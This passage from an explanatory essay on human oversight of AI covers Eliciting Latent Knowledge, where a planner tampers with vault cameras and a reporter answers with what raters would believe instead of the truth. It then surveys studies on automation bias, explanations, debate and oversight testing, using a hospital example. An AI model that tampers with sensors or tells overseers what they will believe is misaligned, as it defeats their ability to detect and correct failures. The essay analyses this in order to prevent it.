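The work is theoretical and includes no experiments. For now, it is useful mainly as a statement of what engineers would have to know about raters to learn from their mistaken ratings.

### Asking the system what really happened

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an AI system to tell the rater about a hidden failure. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may contain the information that a camera has been tampered with, because it needs this to predict the picture, but the picture doesn't show it.

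Suppose the camera watches a diamond in a vault. The human's causal model is smaller than the AI's:

- human's model: diamond in the vault → picture
- AI's model: diamond in the vault → camera → picture, and tampering → camera

Engineers add a part to the AI, called a reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on answers from people who have watched the video. The reporter can do well in at least two ways. An honest reporter looks up the diamond in the AI's model and translates the result into human terms. Another kind works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that.

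| What happened | What the picture shows | Honest answer | Answer a person would believe | Answer used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it | Empty vault | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and put a photograph in front of the camera | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes, if a person is fooled |

The two reporters differ only in the last row. If the engineers leave such cases out of the training data, both reporters score perfectly. If they include them, the person's mistaken answer counts as correct and training penalises the honest reporter. More data of the same kind doesn't change this. The engineers could stage some thefts and label them correctly, but that would cover only the tricks they have thought of.

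According to *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, the core difficulty is learning how to map between the AI's model of the world and the human's. The vault example makes this look easier than it is because both models contain a diamond. But a capable AI's model may divide up the world quite differently from a person's, and then it isn't obvious which of the AI's variables to look up.

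Engineers could also favour honest reporters in a way that doesn't depend on their answers being correct. A reporter that predicts human beliefs uses only what a person can see, so hidden facts shouldn't affect its answers. Engineers could therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the AI's internal state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that a person would consider consistent with the picture. Its answers then vary a great deal without being any more honest.

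Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs directly from their model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing. The method may have missed the relevant information, but a small model may also write a wrong program without any internal sign that the program is wrong, in which case no method could get an honest report from it.

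### Could causal structure reveal the honest reporter?

Christiano has also considered whether causal structure could separate the two reporters. People believe that a dog causes barking. In an honest reporter, the answers to "Is there a dog?" and "Is there barking?" go together because dogs cause barking in the AI's model. In the other reporter, they go together because a person who saw and heard the recording would believe both. The answers match, but they come about differently:

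- honest: dog → barking, with each answer translated from its own variable
- predicting beliefs: dog → barking → recording → what a person believes about the dog and about the barking

Interventions are one way to use this difference. If someone removes the dog and plays a recording of barking, an honest reporter will say that there is no dog. But this separates the two reporters only if the intervention fools the person who supplies the answers. Engineers who can produce such cases, and know the truth about them, could add them to the training data, so they gain nothing by appealing to causes.

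Counterfactual questions have a similar problem. Engineers could ask the reporter about a nearby world in which the person would be mistaken, and treat what a person in the actual world says about it as the correct answer. But the reporter could learn to predict what people in the actual world would say, which Christiano thinks is only slightly harder than predicting their ordinary beliefs.

Christiano finds it more promising to look at why the answers agree. In an honest reporter, anyone can confirm the link between the dog and the barking by examining that part of the AI's model and the two translations. The link would hold even if the rest of the model were replaced with nonsense. In a reporter that predicts people's beliefs, the link depends on nearly everything, including the recording and how people interpret it. So if confirming a simple relationship took a lot of extra computation,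 that would be a warning sign. Christiano says he doesn't yet have a good grasp of this kind of argument.

A more exact version uses what people believe about independence. For example, someone may believe that rain makes a nurse late only by flooding the road:

- rain → flooded road → late nurse

If rain makes the nurse late only by flooding the road, then once we know whether the road is flooded, knowing whether it rained should not help us further in predicting whether she is late. Engineers could check whether a reporter's answers follow this rule. Answers that predict a person's beliefs will often break it, because the person infers all three facts from the same evidence, which makes the person's beliefs about them correlated.

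But honest answers may break the rule too. Rain also slows traffic on roads that aren't flooded, so the rule is false, and a reporter that described the rain, the road and the nurse correctly would fail the check. Christiano expects this to be common, because people's causal models are simplified and their independence rules hold only roughly, perhaps only in familiar conditions. He thinks the problem is approachable and suggests looking for extra correlations that only a reporter of human beliefs would introduce. Until someone can distinguish these from correlations that people have overlooked, the check will penalise honest answers wherever the human's causal model is wrong.

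## Improving overseers' understanding and deciding when it is not enough

Omar believes the follow-up programme cuts readmissions by 16 percentage points, but it raises them by 2. The hospital can give him better data, teach him what he doesn't know, or change how he receives the AI system's advice. If none of that works, it has to stop relying on his judgement.

### Better data and training

Outcome data with a fair comparison group should come first. If the hospital draws lots for places in the programme, Omar can compare the two groups' overall readmission rates, even if he has never considered illness as a factor. The figures should come from records the AI system doesn't write, unlike the reminder program's clean log.

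Accuracy figures are harder to interpret without a comparison group. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, yet only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. Officials don't see that figure when they use the system. Showing it to them would probably make them more cautious, but the figure doesn't prove that the other eight in ten ratings were wrong, because some of those prisoners may have avoided reoffending as a result of officials acting on the rating.

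Training is the next step. A trainer could show Omar the arrow he missed, from illness at discharge to the AI system's pick, and have him work through the readmissions table one risk group at a time. The evidence for such training is indirect. Lessons on the scientific method gave people some protection against causal illusions, but verbal instruction helped people control a simulated system only if they also talked aloud as they worked. Omar should therefore practise on real decisions and explain his reasoning. The hospital should then retest him on a different problem, such as the school's reading app, to check that he can spot a new confounder and hasn't just memorised the one in the readmissions table.

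Understanding cause and effect won't stop an overseer from deferring to an AI system. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites research showing that training reduces some aspects of automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. A warning can help a little. Vicente and Matute found that lay people who had been warned that the AI might make errors picked up less of its bias.

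### Explanations of the AI system's outputs

An explanation is supposed to let the overseer compare the AI system's reasons with her own knowledge. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, which reports five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources staff. Each participant read 16 CVs and decided which applicants met the criteria for a job. Half of the applicants did. Most participants also got advice, which was right for three-quarters of the CVs.

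In three of the experiments, some participants saw an explanation with the advice, either a heatmap of the words that most influenced the AI's advice or a bar chart of how fully the applicant met each criterion. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Type of explanation | No advice | Advice only | Advice with explanation | Either kind of advice, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
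| Heatmap | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 61.1% |
| Heatmap, with a different time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 62.1% |
| Bar chart | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 63.0% |

People did about 10 percentage points worse with wrong advice than with no advice, and explanations did not significantly reduce their reliance on wrong advice. In the first experiment, people who followed wrong advice evidently didn't know it was wrong, since they rated it about as highly as people who followed right advice rated theirs.

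Other studies have found that people do better with explanations, including *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) suggests a reason for the mixed results: explanations reduced overreliance on AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones. An explanation can direct an overseer to the relevant evidence, but she still has to know what the evidence means. If the hospital's system explained that it had picked a patient because he had few earlier admissions, Ruth would notice a possible confounder, but Omar would think the reason was sensible.

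In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), even correct explanations misled people into agreeing with an AI's wrong advice. People did better when the explanation and the advice were both right or both wrong. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the benefits and risks of explanations in diagnosing skin disease vary with the user's expertise. So a hospital can't assume that an explanation that helped dermatologists will also help its nurses.

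### Judging before seeing the answer

People who see the AI's answer first may adjust too little from it when forming their own, which psychologists call anchoring. Asking overseers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's answer should prevent this.

Agudo and colleagues tested the idea with 150 lay people, who read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2 per cent got it right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who judged it afterwards.

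But the advantage didn't last. Once people in the first group had seen the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it, only 43.2 per cent gave the right answer, compared with 34.2 per cent of the other group at the same step. That difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment with 260 people and clearer evidence, about 30 per cent of each group answered all three misleading cases correctly with the AI's assessment on screen. The heart-sounds trial also found no overall benefit from answering first.

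Of the 74 people in the first experiment who had judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong advice, 32 kept or chose the right answer, and 32 compromised by settling on "medium". A hospital that counted only agreement with wrong advice would miss the failures of those who compromised.

Judging first is still worth doing, because it records what the overseer thought before the AI could influence her. Agudo and colleagues suggest going further by having the person decide, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party examine any disagreement. That would have preserved many of the correct first answers, though it takes more of everyone's time.

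### Arguments for both answers

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that decision aids stop recommending an answer and instead show the evidence for and against each option. The user then has to weigh the evidence rather than defer to a recommendation.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested something similar with 192 people. Each answered four difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, with help from an AI that had got three of the four right. Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. Everyone could then question the AI freely and ask it for the answer, so the study did not test withholding the recommendation.

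| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People who then questioned the AI | 69% |
| People who read both arguments and questioned the AI | 73% |
| The AI alone | 75% |

The 4-point gain from the arguments wasn't statistically significant. It came from people who had read both arguments doing better on the questions the AI had got wrong. They were less easily swayed in general. On average, they roughly tripled the odds they gave to the AI's answer, while the others multiplied them by five. However, their final probabilities were slightly less accurate by a standard measure that penalises confident mistakes.

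Neither group beat the AI alone, so an organisation that cared only about the number of correct answers would have done at least as well using only the AI. An organisation might still prefer the arguments if an error by the AI would do much more harm than an error by a person. Having people search for evidence themselves isn't a safe substitute, because in a second study Recchia and colleagues found that people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

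### Regular practice without AI

Overseers who still do some of the work themselves will probably keep the skills they need to check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that organisations adopt procedures to preserve these skills, rotate people to keep them attentive, and teach them to recognise signs of fatigue.

How much practice an overseer needs is unknown, and the colonoscopy studies conflict on whether skills fade at all. Practice alone also won't teach Omar a causal link he never knew about. He needs to find out how his patients fared and compare their outcomes fairly, or he will become more confident in the same mistake. The hospital can also use the practice sessions to measure how well he does unaided.

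### Debate and written critiques

The remedies so far leave the overseer to find the AI's mistakes, but another AI might help. In **debate**, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The honest side should have an advantage if refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

Omar could use a debate to assess the follow-up programme. One side would cite the 18 and 34 per cent figures, and the other would reply that the enrolled patients were healthier to begin with. Omar would only have to recognise that this is a good objection, not think of it himself. But a debater on the wrong side can invent a confounder, and Omar can't tell it from a real one without data on it.

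Researchers usually compare debate with **consultancy**, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of AI is structured like consultancy, since a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer. In early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy. Stronger consultants lowered it, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right.

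Newer experiments test people who start with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the most recent experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half to begin with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each writing three short contributions, and had no hidden text.

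| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Group vote after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6 per cent is not much better than guessing between the two statements. The debate group also started lower, so some of its 16-point gain may be a return towards chance. Comparing final scores avoids this problem, but the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, too few to distinguish a 9-point difference from luck.

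The voting results are more useful to an organisation that has several overseers. Carro and colleagues calculated them by combining answers that people had given separately. When judges discussed the debate together, their accuracy stayed at about 62 or 63 per cent. Confidence also helped predict accuracy. Judgements made with at least 85 per cent confidence were right 75 per cent of the time, though they made up only about a quarter of the total. A hospital could act on those confident judgements and send the rest to someone else.

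Replacing the human judges with cheaper AI models may not solve the problem. Debate significantly raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but significantly lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

A written critique is simpler, because one AI lists the faults in a piece of work and a person evaluates them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise, so better critics may only offset the added difficulty.

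Critiques can also make overseers' judgments too similar. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people and one paper are too few to prove much, but the authors name anchoring on the critique as a risk. If anchoring does occur, giving every overseer the same critique would undo the benefit of having several overseers, since a vote helps only if people make different mistakes.

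### When support leaves nothing to decide

Some support systems go further and block options that they classify as unsafe. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects overseers by having 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flights, and something went wrong in every one, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The participant then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six possible actions or reject them all.

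Some participants could choose any of the six actions. For others, a simulated AI greyed out all but four, two or one, and it never removed the correct action. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about it.

People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with a choice. They also felt that they had caused it less and had known less. Accuracy in the first nine flights rose only in this group. Cutting the options from six to two made no detectable difference.

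Participants reasonably felt less responsible, since someone who can only press one button or do nothing has little causal power, and they hardly ever chose to do nothing. It is harder to interpret why they felt they knew less, because the researchers didn't test what they knew. Participants may have understood the situation less well, or they may have understood it but had no use for what they knew.

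Either way, the only support that improved performance also removed the overseer's role. A hospital that wants that improvement should consider blocking the unsafe action automatically and giving the overseer work that needs her judgement. Keeping her at the button will add no protection, but she could still be blamed if something goes wrong.

### Omar's record

To choose among these remedies, the hospital needs Omar's test results in one place. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that scores teaching videos, shows how to collect some of them. Twelve experts first scored the videos alone, then saw the AI's scores. The researchers had changed 26 of those scores by at least two points and used 80 correct ones for comparison. With this design, researchers can see what each expert can do unaided, which errors she catches and which correct scores she rejects. About a quarter of the scores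 were wrong, though, and a hospital should plant a smaller share.

Some of the planted errors should be large, because we can't assume that overseers who let small mistakes pass will stop serious ones. In the experiment in *Putting a human in the loop*, people adjusted 64 per cent of recommendations with smaller errors and 60 per cent of those with the largest errors.

Here is Omar's record. The last four rows are invented.

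| Test | Omar's result | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the causal graph | Omits the arrow from illness to the AI system's pick | Train him on confounding |
| Predicting readmissions if all 1,000 patients enrolled | Says 18%; the answer is 27% | Retest him after the training |
| Predicting the AI system's picks | 90 of 100 right, but by the wrong rule | Show him the actual rule |
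| Judging a drug that does nothing (ΔP = 0) | Correctly calls it useless | Nothing |
| Rejecting picks with clerical errors | 17 of 20 | Nothing |
| Rejecting picks with causal errors | 8 of 20 | Add a second person for now |
| Rejecting correct picks | 38 of 760 | Nothing |

The drug test shows that Omar does compare treated with untreated patients, and goes wrong only when the two groups differed from the start. He therefore needs a lesson on confounding, and another lesson on comparing rates would waste his time. His low score on causal errors fits this, although with only 20 cases his true rate could be from about 20 to 60 per cent.

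Training helps when overseers lack specific knowledge that someone can identify and teach. It is a poor remedy for tiredness, or for pay that rewards overseers for agreeing with the system.

**A second person** helps if she makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two overseers each catch 60 per cent of errors and wrongly reject 10 per cent of correct outputs, and the hospital rejects whatever either of them rejects. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84 per cent of errors and wrongly reject 19 per cent of correct outputs. But if both overlook the same causal link, they will miss the same errors, and the hospital will gain nothing by paying a second overseer. It should therefore pair Omar with Ruth rather than with a colleague who took the same course as he did. Overseers in Faas and colleagues' exam-marking workshops wanted to exchange views with their peers. This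 may well make the work more bearable, but the voting results suggest that they should write down their answers first.

A randomised trial should replace Omar's judgement when the answer depends on something nobody has recorded. If the hospital had no data on illness, even Ruth couldn't estimate the programme's effect. By the usual standards, about 115 patients in each group are enough to test Omar's claim of a 16-point benefit, but detecting the true 2-point harm would take about 7,500 in each. With its 1,000 patients, the hospital could establish that the programme does far less good than Omar thinks, but not whether it does slight harm. Knowing that the benefit is so much smaller may be enough for the hospital to decide that the nurses' time is better spent on other work.

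Not deploying is the right choice when a failure would be serious and no other measure would catch it in time. Suppose the hospital wanted the AI system to decide which patients could safely go home early. Deaths would be rare, so a trial might take years to reveal a problem. If overseers also missed most planted errors and nobody else had the information to catch such errors, the hospital should leave the decision with its doctors.

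The pass mark depends on what the hospital wants from oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either the person or the AI could alone. Omar might be good enough for the first aim but not the last. If the AI performs better without an overseer and its mistakes are easy to correct, the hospital may do best to remove the overseer from individual decisions and check a sample of them instead.

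### Who has to show that oversight works

Organisations often adopt an AI system on the promise that a person will watch it, before they know whether the person can. Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that none required testing beforehand how people and the algorithm work together. He wants governments to presume that oversight doesn't work, and agencies to show that it does before they adopt an algorithm. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, lists what overseers must be able to do.

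His proposal has two stages. First, the agency writes a report that answers two questions:

- Is the algorithm appropriate for this decision at all? Green would ban some uses outright, such as predictive policing, however accurate the system. For the rest, the answer depends on how much the decision needs human discretion and how far careful tests support the algorithm.
- Can people oversee it? Researchers would test this with lay people, then with practitioners in a laboratory. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that people could do the oversight expected of them. It would also need a plan to keep monitoring afterwards, for instance by tracking overrides.

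Then the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green bases this on a law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. He also argues that if leaders adopt a system without evidence that staff can oversee it, they shouldn't be able to hold the staff responsible when it fails.

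One objection is that a small clinic can't do this much testing for every tool it buys. Omar had to review 800 picks just to build his record, which takes more than 13 hours at a minute each, and people also had to prepare the errors and agree on the right answers. Green limits the requirement to high-stakes uses and starts with tests on lay people because those are quick. Suppliers could also run one test for many clinics, though each clinic would still have to check its own staff and procedures.

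Waiting for the agency to gather evidence also harms patients if doctors make more mistakes without the system than with it. That harm is a reason to test quickly, or to introduce the system in some randomly chosen wards and measure the results, but not to assume that the overseer works.

The more serious objection is that tests don't resemble the work. Tests with lay people can reveal that a screen is confusing, but not whether a nurse would notice a dangerous prescription. Even tests with practitioners may overrate or underrate them. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, only 16.7 per cent of participants accepted the AI's wrong assessment, while officials who use RisCanvi accept nearly all its ratings. These figures aren't directly comparable, since many of RisCanvi's ratings may be right, but they suggest that a laboratory can make overseers look more independent than they are. A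 laboratory test based only on the official records would have underrated the child-welfare staff, who had also heard the callers.

Green proposes that overseers first pass a test in the laboratory and then continue to be tested at work. An overseer who fails under easy conditions, with time to think and no queue of patients, is unlikely to do better on a busy ward. Those who pass can move on to a trial period, during which the hospital should keep planting errors and leaving some patients out at random.
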